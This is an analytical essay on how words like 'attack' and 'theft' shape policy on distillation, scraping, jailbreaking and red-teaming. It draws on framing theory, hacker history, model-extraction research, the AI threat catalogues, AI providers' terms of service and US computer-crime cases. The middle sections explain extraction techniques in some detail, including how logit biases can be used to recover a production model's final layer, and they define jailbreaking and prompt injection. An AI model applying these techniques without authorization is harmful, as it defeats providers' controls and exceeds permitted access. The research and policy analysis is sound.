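# How Security Labels for Distillation, Scraping, Jailbreaking and Red-Teaming Shape AI Policy and Research

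## What a security label is and what it does

A security label is a word or phrase, such as "attack", "theft" or "exploit", that classifies a practice as a threat. In artificial intelligence, people often apply these labels to activities that others regard as engineering, business or research. Security framing means describing a practice as a threat, so that security measures seem the fitting response. A company that believes it is under attack closes accounts, and a legislator who agrees may draft sanctions.

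The disputes concern language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. A model's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Others offer a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the owner's service. They can type into a chat window or write software that submits text and receives the model's answers through an API (application programming interface). Customers accept terms of service, a contract that sets out what they may do with the service.

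Most disputes over security labels concern four practices. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Scraping is the automated copying of content from websites, a common way to gather training text. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. Red-teaming is testing a system as an adversary would, in order to find its flaws. These definitions don't depend on who is acting or with whose permission, so people can disagree about how to label the same act. For example, a company may close a stranger's account for using the same jailbreak prompts that its own employees use to red-team its model.

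Social scientists have studied this kind of naming for decades, mostly outside computing. Their work on framing, securitization and boundary-work helps separate what a label describes from what people use it to do.

### Framing

Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular understanding. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy, though a given text may contain only some of these. In the cold war frame, Entman's example from American foreign news, journalists treated certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

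Wording alone can change what people choose. In an experiment that Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent preferred a program certain to save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain program, under which 400 people would die.

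A label is about the shortest frame there is. In "distillation attack", the problem is a loss to the owner of the copied model, the cause is a hostile outsider, the judgment is that the outsider did wrong, and the remedy is some form of defense or punishment. "Training on another model's answers" describes the same requests and replies without implying any of this. What a label omits also matters, since nothing in "distillation attack" prompts a reader to ask whether the outsider paid for the answers. Entman also cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience.

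Counting alarming words in press releases does not prove that readers have adopted a frame, because salience depends on the reader as well as the text. Entman notes that someone with strong civil-liberties convictions might reject mandatory AIDS testing even if a pollster described the issue purely as one of public health.

### Securitization

Securitization is narrower than framing, which can apply to any subject. It is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies unusual measures. The standard statement of the theory is *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998), and scholars call its approach the Copenhagen School.

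The idea comes from the philosophy of language. Some utterances perform an action instead of describing one, as when a person says "I do" at a wedding. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, explains how Wæver extended this idea to politics. A state leader who calls something a security problem appears to be reporting a fact, but is also claiming a special right to deal with it.

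The full process has three steps: a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a way of life; an audience accepts the claim; and measures outside normal political procedure follow. Until the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", which can fail. Baele and Thomson give the 2014 Ebola epidemic as a clear case of the whole sequence. Barack Obama called the outbreak a potential threat to global security, made it a national security priority and announced a military command center in Liberia.

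The Copenhagen School generally regarded securitization as a bad outcome because it leaves less room for political debate. Stefan Elbe's research on HIV/AIDS suggests the effects are more mixed. Calling the epidemic a security issue can bring attention and money, but it also shifts the response from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations and favors national action over cooperation. Other scholars think the damage is overstated, and Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when securitization is morally right.

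Critics complain that the concept of securitization has stretched to cover almost anything, and some regard it as just a branch of framing theory. They also complain that its users seldom explain how they chose the speeches they analyze. Both are good reasons to apply the original test strictly to AI. A company's blog post that uses the word "threat" is at most a securitizing move. To call the matter securitized, one has to point to an audience that accepted the claim and to a measure that ordinary rules would not have allowed. One later amendment seems worth keeping. Scholars of border control found that fences and shared databases can establish migration as a security matter without a dramatic speech, and automatic filters on an AI service could plausibly work the same way.

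### Boundary-work

The third idea concerns the people who do the labeling and their standing. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) noticed that scientists separated science from other activities every day, even though philosophers had failed to agree on what the difference was. Gieryn calls this boundary-work. Scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark other activities as non-science. They do it to expand into territory that another profession claims, to shut out rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur", or to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders.

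The characteristics people attribute to science depend on what they contrast it with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he contrasted it with the work of engineers, whose inventions were plainly useful.

Gieryn's last case is close to current arguments about AI. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, on the grounds that they had potential military applications and that Soviet bloc scientists were attending. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded with a report on scientific communication and national security. The panel separated basic university research from technology and attributed the leaks to equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. It concluded that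 government should leave nearly all scientific communication alone. But it blurred the line between research and technology when it reminded legislators that basic science feeds technology and deserves more money. Gieryn does not accuse the panel of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied and the panel stressed whichever side served its purpose.

### From "hacker" to "security researcher"

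All three ideas apply to computer security, from which the AI disputes directly descend. In the early 1980s, sensational press coverage tied the word "hacker" to crime. *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems*, by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, described the prevailing view that hackers were unethical, irresponsible and "a serious danger to society", but her own early findings were that they were learners and explorers who wanted to help. By 2020 HackerOne, a company that connects hackers with organizations willing to pay for reports of flaws, had 1,700 companies and government agencies on its platform, according to Security Magazine.

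Goerzen and Coleman (2022), in *Wearing Many Hats*, reconstruct the change from archives and dozens of interviews. Part of the change was a new rule about publishing security flaws. In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list for discussing them. At the time, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University processed reports of flaws and issued advisories that were often vague. On Bugtraq anyone could post the details directly. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that administrators could defend their systems only if they knew what attackers already knew, and that publicity would force vendors to fix the flaws. Opponents replied that it helped attackers, and that pressuring vendors this way amounted to extortion.

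In Entman's terms, the list's users changed every part of the frame. They redefined the problem from break-ins to defective software and moved the blame from the intruder to the vendor who had ignored a warning. Someone who published a flaw could claim to be serving software users, and the remedy became repair instead of prosecution.

Bugtraq involved boundary-work from the start. Chasin's welcome message said that the list was not about "cracking systems", and moderation, which began in 1995, also kept out material such as credit card numbers and booby-trapped code. Some members dropped their pseudonyms so that employers could credit them with their work. Hackers also sorted themselves into white, gray and black hats according to their willingness to work inside or outside the law. *From subversives to CEOs*, the abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's report, describes Bugtraq as a trading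 zone where hackers, academics and vendors' staff met, and where hackers could recast themselves as "security researchers".

A new name only works if others accept it, and Microsoft was the hardest to win over. Hackers spent years documenting flaws in its products, and according to the interviewees the company mostly stonewalled. In July 1997, a Microsoft marketing director conceded to a trade newspaper that hackers "do a service". Shortly before, Microsoft employees had met three of the company's critics at a private dinner in Las Vegas, and one of the critics later said he had nearly walked out. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft later hired some of its former adversaries.

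Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws, grew out of the same pressure. Goerzen and Coleman trace the early experiments partly to companies' wish to get ahead of public disclosure. Bounties settled by contract much of what the mailing lists had argued about. The company invites the search, sets its limits and pays for the result, so a finder who keeps to the terms is a supplier rather than an intruder.

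Not everyone accepted the new name. The security specialist Marcus Ranum wrote in an article published by USENIX, a computing association, that former black hats had gone legitimate because there was money in it and they could carry on much as before. A columnist for Information Security Magazine (2001) shared his complaint that people were hunting for flaws to have something to disclose. Columnists at InfoWorld, who supported full disclosure, reported that a faction of the industry wanted such material made illegal. The name also did not give reliable legal protection, as the 2001 arrest of the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov showed.

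Securitization fits this history less well. The early alarm about hackers did have speakers and a claimed danger, but the change of name moved the threat from the person to the flaw instead of returning computer security to ordinary politics. Government spending on security rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Goerzen and Coleman doubt that hackers would have counted as credible experts at that moment without the previous decade's work. A word that had counted against them now helped them earn a living. The verb "attack" also stayed in use. A 2005 post on the Dailydave mailing list defined security researchers as people who "attack" software on their own laboratory systems so that others can fix it.

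Some of this history comes from people who benefited from the outcome, including a member of the Boston hacking group L0pht, so it is likely to favor hackers. But a security practitioner who was present for much of the period wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that it captured events very well. The causes are harder to establish, because the dot-com boom and the year-2000 computer scare also raised demand for people who knew how to break into systems, and some hackers would surely have found jobs whatever they were called.

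### Testing a label

Three questions apply to any practice that someone calls an attack: who uses the label, who accepts it, and what rule or practice changes as a result? The last is the hardest to answer, because money, competition or war may explain a new rule better than the label that preceded it.

Even complete answers would not show that a label is wrong. Interested parties are often right, and they may be the first to notice a danger because they stand to lose from it. Whether "attack" fits a given act depends on what the person did, what access they had and what harm resulted. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrative access to a Windows NT machine extract its scrambled passwords. Microsoft, which was marketing NT as more secure than its rival Unix, denied that the tool exposed a security flaw. Hackers, who could build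 their reputations by saying so, insisted that it did. Both sides had something to gain, and most of the security community judged that the hackers were right.

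## The word "attack" in machine-learning research

Academics wrote about attacks on machine-learning models well before AI companies complained of "distillation attacks". They borrowed the word from computer security, where people also use it for tests on their own equipment, as in the Dailydave post.

### Adversarial examples

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace adversarial machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The word "attack" fit because spammers were trying to beat the filters. They misspelled suspicious words, and in 2005 they began hiding their text inside images. By 2006 researchers distinguished attacks that corrupt a model's training data from those that mislead a trained model.

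Another group came to the subject from image recognition and didn't use the word "attack" at first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a neural network recognized correctly and searched for tiny pixel changes that would make it give a wrong answer. They succeeded every time. In one set of slightly altered photographs, the network labeled every picture an ostrich. They called the altered inputs "adversarial examples" and the weakness a "blind spot".

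*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of how tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m. Shifting every input by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the total, raises it by ε × m × n. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the total rises by 10. A picture has so many pixels that changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the total.

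Both papers discuss vulnerability, and Goodfellow and colleagues mention an adversary, but neither paper calls the method an attack. The researchers mostly wanted to know how networks learn, and they used the altered images as training data. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, this training cut a network's error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

Researchers on the security side used the word from the start. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) simulated an attacker altering a malicious PDF file to get it past a malware detector. They specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change the file, then made the attacker steadily stronger to show designers how each detector failed. The two vocabularies have since merged. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)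 divides earlier research into "attack" and "defense" methods and places Goodfellow and colleagues' paper under "attack".

### Stealing models through their answers

Model extraction means reproducing a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues studied services from Amazon, BigML and others that let customers train a model on their own data and, in some cases, charge other people for its predictions. Most of these services returned a probability with each answer, which made the models easy to copy.

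Their simplest result concerns logistic regression, a common kind of model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone can reverse the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

In this equation, x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. The sender knows x and the API returns p, so each answer gives one linear equation. There are d weights and one constant to find, so d + 1 independent queries are enough.

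With two features, that means three queries. Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is 0.5.

- The input (0, 0) returns p = 0.6225. The left side of the equation comes to 0.5, which is b.
- The input (1, 0) returns 0.9241. The left side is 2.5, which is the first weight plus b, so the first weight is 2.
- The input (0, 1) returns 0.3775. The left side is −0.5, so the second weight is −1.

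The copy can now compute outputs for inputs that nobody has sent to the original. For (1, 1), it gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.8176, exactly as the original would. Any three inputs are enough to build the copy, as long as they don't lie on one straight line.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy models of this kind, and never more than 113. The number doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on. On Amazon's live service, they copied a model that recognizes handwritten digits with 650 queries, for 7 cents, and one that predicts income with 1,485 queries, for 15 cents. On BigML, they copied decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of branching questions. A tree trained on credit records took 1,150 queries, and one trained on a survey about steak took 4,013. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When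 a service returned only the answer, without a probability, copying took up to 100 times as many queries but was still possible.

The "victims" were models trained in the researchers' own accounts. The researchers used only the published interfaces and told the affected services about their results in February 2016. They noted that others had used similar techniques "in a non-adversarial setting" to interpret or compress neural networks, and cited a 2015 paper on distillation by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In both settings, someone queries one model and builds another from its answers. Researchers called this compression when the same people owned both models, and extraction when one party was copying another's model.

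### Part of a commercial language model

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied extraction to language models then in commercial use. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they recovered a model's last layer, which produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The layer computes the scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a matrix. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The open-weight model LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while its h is between 4,096 and 8,192 depending on the version.

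Since all the scores come from only h numbers, the score lists for different prompts can't vary independently. Once someone has collected h lists, every further list is a combination of the earlier ones, so they can find h by seeing when this starts to happen. They can also use the same data to recover the matrix that turns the h numbers into scores, but only up to an unknown transformation that no number of queries can remove.

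Commercial APIs didn't return full score lists, so the researchers rebuilt them. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a fixed reference token. They then read the values, subtracted the bonus and repeated the process with the next four.

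*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports extracting the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. They did not extract those models' full matrices, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

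OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, confirmed the results and asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures. The team, which included one OpenAI employee and many from Google DeepMind, deleted the extracted data. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and sent advance copies of the paper to others that might be. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defenses include refusing requests that combine score bonuses with probabilities, which makes the extraction about ten times as expensive.

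Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. They left open whether stealing weights is a greater threat to developers than distillation, which needs only a model's ordinary answers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) continues this work on the theoretical side, studying how efficiently someone could copy simpler kinds of language model through queries.

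### The official lists

Three catalogues have brought this vocabulary from research papers into security practice. One is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose subtitle includes the words "attacks and mitigations". The current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), follows one from 2024 by the same lead authors. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Biggio and colleagues did, and is intended to give later standards a common language.

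MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used against AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the catalogue began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and took its present name in 2021. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also a nonprofit, ranks the ten main security risks of applications built on language models and published its latest list in August 2026.

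| Practice | NIST (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | In part, as model extraction | "Extract AI Model" | No category of its own |
| Scraping | No category | No category | No category |
| Jailbreaking | A type of prompting attack | "LLM Jailbreak" | Falls under prompt injection |
| Red-teaming | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |

ATLAS comes closest to listing distillation. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Extract AI Model*, describes an adversary who repeatedly queries a victim's private model and trains another model on the answers. Apart from the words "adversary", "victim" and "private", this describes ordinary distillation. OWASP, by contrast, dropped "model theft" as a category in its 2025 edition, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and put copying through an API under excessive resource use.

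Scraping is probably missing because the catalogues cover threats to AI systems, and scraping is mostly something AI developers do to other people's websites. Red-teamers use the catalogues. Security teams treat the OWASP ranking as a red-teaming checklist, and MITRE (2026) has developed playbooks for imitating prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. Injected text therefore belongs to the same ATLAS technique whether an intruder or an employee wrote it.

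An entry doesn't prove that anyone has caused harm. Since 2025 ATLAS has graded the evidence for each technique, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the grade "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. A laboratory result alone can therefore support an entry about what adversaries do. OWASP's definition of prompt injection doesn't require an attacker, since a legitimate user's input counts if it changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend. OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded cases.

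### Three senses of "attack"

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for a role, an unauthorized act and an accusation.

In machine-learning research, the attacker is a role in a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an opponent wants, knows and can do. Researchers take this role to find out how a system fails. The word "attack" can also describe something a person does to a system without the permission of whoever controls it, or be used to accuse someone of wrongdoing.

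Carlini and colleagues' paper separates these senses, because they attacked models with the owner's consent. They use "attack" for a role, that of an imagined adversary who can only send queries to the API and read the replies. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but they ran the extraction only on OpenAI's models, because those were the only ones for which they could get advance permission. They accuse nobody, and they thank OpenAI for its help. The title still uses the word "Stealing", which can't be meant literally when the owner has agreed. Titles like this are something of a tradition in the field. For example, the bibliography of *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) includes "Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit".

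Tramèr and colleagues' experiment is a harder case. They owned the models they copied but not the services that hosted them. They report telling the services about their results but don't mention asking permission beforehand. They also argue that a customer who extracts a model could deprive a service of the prediction fees it relies on to recover training costs. Whether their experiment was unauthorized depends on whose permission counts under contracts and computer-crime law.

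Writers can easily slip from describing an attacker's role to making an accusation. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) defines model stealing by what the adversary can query and doesn't know. A few sentences later, it states that stealing a trained model "essentially constitutes intellectual property theft". But theft depends on permission, which the definition never mentions. Anyone who cites the research literature to show that a competitor committed an attack makes the same mistake. The literature shows that copying is possible and what resources it takes, but proving wrongdoing requires separate evidence about what the competitor was allowed to do.

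### The political critique

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, 2020) argues that even the role of attacker carries a bias. Its main example is facial recognition, which governments, employers and landlords typically deploy and which often gives the people it scans no say. Someone who resists the system may be a criminal, but may also be a pro-democracy protester or an academic checking whom the training data left out. Security researchers call all of them attackers. After the US defense research agency DARPA announced in 2019 that machine learning must be safe and impossible to deceive, Albert and colleagues asked who it was meant to be safe from.

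They give three examples of attacks that can serve the public:

- Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, could help a person find out whether a facial recognition company had used their photograph, and perhaps sue.
- Adversarial examples could let photographers publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them to automatic identification.
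- Extracting a lender's model may be one of the only ways to learn whether it relies on race or gender.

A defense that blocks these techniques also blocks their beneficial uses, because the system can't tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Albert and colleagues also describe an arms race in which protesters wear masks, then clothing and glasses designed to confuse the software, until the state switches from face recognition to identifying people by their irises or walk. They admit that the scenario may sound far-fetched, although most of its steps rest on published techniques. The scenario is better evidence of what could happen than of what defensive research has caused.

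The best reason to keep the word "attack" is that deliberate interference differs measurably from accident. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. It classified none correctly when the images had much smaller changes chosen to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on random noise misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial images, compared with 17.9 percent for one trained on adversarial images. Neutral terms such as "perturbation" or "query" would not convey this difference.

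Biggio and Roli argue that designers should simulate attacks before releasing a system, because those who wait for real opponents will always be a step behind. These simulations can change which model designers choose, since the model that is more accurate on ordinary data may fail sooner under attack.

Albert and colleagues don't ask anyone to abandon the word "attack", and they list their own examples under the heading "Desirable attacks on ML". They want companies to refuse to strengthen a system against attackers where human rights are at risk, as when an authoritarian government uses facial recognition on protesters, and they want engineers to ask how the products they secure will be used. They took these proposals from efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry, where they concede that voluntary rules have had limited success in stopping systematic abuse.

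## Authorization: terms of service and computer-crime law

Most of the labels depend on whether a system's owner allowed what someone did to it. OpenAI, for example, allowed Carlini and colleagues' extraction. The University of Michigan interview *Unpacking DeepSeek* describes distillation as normal practice when the stronger model's license permits it, and notes that OpenAI's terms don't.

Owners of online services use contracts to limit what customers may do, for example by banning them from training competing models. They also restrict access with measures such as passwords and account bans. A customer can break the contract without bypassing any access control, by sending ordinary questions from a paid account and training a competing model on the replies. American computer-crime law treats these two kinds of limit very differently.

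### What five companies allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids consumers to use its answers to develop competing models, to try to discover the components of its models, or to bypass its safety measures. Businesses and developers accept a separate agreement. The May 2025 edition banned reverse engineering and defined it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", so customers who accepted the ban also accepted the researchers' terms for what it covered. Customers could still train models that sort or classify data, provided they kept them in-house, and could customize OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. OpenAI has since issued an edition dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

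Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ban competing products and models unless the company has expressly approved them. Anthropic can also suspend a customer over a "risk to or attack on" its services, but it doesn't define "attack". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly ban developers who use its Gemini models from building competing models and from extracting or replicating any component.

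The strictest of the five is SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was called xAI until 2026. Its acceptable use policy, SpaceXSI (2026), lists distilling, jailbreaking and adversarial prompting alongside viruses and malware. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses forbids customers to train any AI system, competing or not, on the company's outputs unless their order form allows it.

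By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) lists "model distillation" in its API terms among the things customers may do with its answers. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so it would gain less from banning distillation than a company that keeps its models closed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms compared | Consumer, January 2026 | Commercial, June 2025 | Gemini API, 2025 | Use policy, August 2026; business, October 2026 | API, January 2025 |
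| Competing models | Banned | Banned unless approved | Banned | Banned; business customers need permission to train any AI on outputs | Allowed |
| Reverse engineering | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | No clause in the API terms |
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned | Left to a separate usage policy | Banned | Banned | No clause in the API terms |
| Barred regions or owners | Embargoed countries and restricted parties | Unsupported regions and sanctioned parties | Anywhere outside listed regions | Sanctioned parties, and companies they own by half or more | Embargoed countries and restricted parties |
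| Exception for research | None | None, though Anthropic can approve a project | None | Only for an official red team or with written consent | Academic research is a listed use |

Some of the regional limits repeat sanctions law, but others are the companies' own policies. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would also refuse service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by firms based in regions Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China.

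OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all assign ownership of the answers to the customer while restricting what the customer does with them. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the restriction therefore binds the customer but not other people who obtain the data. On this view, if a customer publishes answers under an open license, a stranger who downloads them can train a competing model without breaching a contract, because the stranger never accepted one. However, Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so a customer who publishes answers for that purpose could be in breach.

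### How the clauses have changed

The ban on competing models predates the recent argument over China. OpenAI's terms already included it in March 2023, along with a ban on reverse engineering (OpenAI, 2023). By December 2024, OpenAI also forbade customers to bypass its safety measures (OpenAI, 2024), and the 2026 consumer terms repeat that clause.

Google has narrowed its restriction on using its services to develop models and widened its ban on copying its own. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited users from developing "machine learning models or related technology" with its services, which, read literally, would have covered a student's spam filter. The March 2024 Gemini API terms restricted only models that competed with two Google products. In May 2024 Google added a ban on extracting or replicating its models, and by 2025 the ban covered every component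 of the service.

xAI adopted the language of security later and more abruptly. In April 2026, its consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibited distilling by name but did not mention jailbreaking. Four months later, the company's new policy named both. The exception for testers also became more formal. In January 2025, xAI let people circumvent safeguards if they belonged to an official red team or had its "official blessing". The second condition has since become "official written consent". A tester could perhaps have argued that an employee's friendly approval by phone was a blessing, but it would not count as written consent.

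The new wording doesn't show that alarm about attacks caused the changes. A company that sells a model has an ordinary commercial reason to keep competitors from training on it. OpenAI said so in 2023 without using the word "attack".

### Enforcement

The companies mostly enforce these clauses by closing accounts. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies accepted some outside testing as legitimate but disagreed about whether OpenAI had gone beyond it.

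Lawsuits over these clauses are much harder to find. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which would have broken its terms, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI and Microsoft ironically accuse DeepSeek of copyright infringement*. In *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* (2025), the law firm Winston & Strawn thought that many AI companies would be in a better position under contract law than with other kinds of claim, but noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its evidence. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, mentions a recent suit over jailbreaking that included a trade-secret claim, but the parties settled before a court reached the merits.

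Companies also appear to tolerate a good deal of distillation. Sokhansanj notes that Musk, testifying in his case against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent and said that AI companies generally distill one another, although xAI banned the practice in its own terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so the public record probably misses some. Both can still ask a court to order a customer to stop. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a startup spent $50,000 on Claude in that period and used the answers to build a competing model, Anthropic could recover at most $50,000, unless the law overrides the limit. SpaceXSI lifts its liability cap for customers who violate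 its acceptable use policy.

### From breach of contract to crime

Breaking a contract is a private matter between the parties, but violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer-crime law, can lead to prison. The act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. A first offense of this kind can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if done for financial gain. Victims can also sue.

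The statute doesn't define "authorization", and for years courts disagreed about whether a computer's owner could define it by contract. If owners could, breaching any clause in the table above might be a crime.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test hiring websites for race and gender discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers and comparing the results. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the academics sued the government, arguing that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution under the CFAA. Judge John Bates, of the federal trial court in Washington, concluded that violating a website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA and dismissed the case as moot without deciding the constitutional question. Part of his reasoning was that people rarely read these terms and companies can change them at will, so attaching criminal penalties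 to them would let each website owner write its own criminal law. He distinguished open websites from those that require authentication, such as a password, to confirm that a user has a right to the information. As a trial court opinion, the decision does not bind other courts.

The Supreme Court interpreted the same words in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had accepted money to look up a license plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction, 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the test is whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether a person can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. Someone who can enter does not exceed authorized access by doing so for a bad reason. She wrote that the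 government's reading would make millions of people criminals for such things as reading the news on a work computer.

Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent compared Van Buren to a parking valet, who may drive a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. The comparison fits the AI companies' complaint well, since they also grant access for some purposes and not others. The majority answered that the CFAA is about entry and that other laws can deal with misuse.

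After *Van Buren*, companies probably gain little by wording their terms as limits on access rather than use. Anthropic's clause forbids customers to "access the Services to build a competing product", which sounds like a limit on access. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) lists anyone who violates the company's policies among the people prohibited from using the service at all. But the majority in *Van Buren* objected to making a crime depend on which of the two wordings a private party had chosen. A footnote leaves open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or whether limits in contracts and policies can count too. Congress could also give the terms more weight. The Model Theft Act, a House bill on copying by foreign parties, relies partly on them.

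The defendants in *United States v. Cuomo* got past a gate on a public state website by entering other people's credentials at its authentication check, then extracted protected records. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, affirmed their convictions. Public access to the website didn't help them because the records behind the check weren't public.

### Gates on a service anyone can buy

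Only a small group of vetted people can use a police database. An AI company usually gives access to anyone in a supported country who has an email address and a payment card. Its login identifies the account making a request and whom to bill, but gives almost no indication of whether that person should see the answer. A distiller with a paid account receives the same kind of answers as everyone else, so it is hard to identify any part of the system that was closed to them.

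Providers often close accounts when they see patterns that suggest distillation. Sokhansanj argues, citing *Cuomo*, that a person who then returns through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies (intermediary computers that hide where a request comes from) is evading a decision to exclude them, and could face civil or even criminal liability.

The comparison is imperfect because the *Cuomo* defendants used real people's credentials to reach those people's protected records, while a banned distiller who opens a new account under an invented name gets ordinary answers on sale to the public. A closer case is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures ran a website that collected its users' Facebook data with their permission. Facebook told the company by letter to stop and blocked its IP address,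 but the company switched addresses and continued. The court held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter, though breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough. The decision predates *Van Buren* and binds only courts in western states. It also concerned data behind a login, unlike *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a later scraping case about pages anyone could open.

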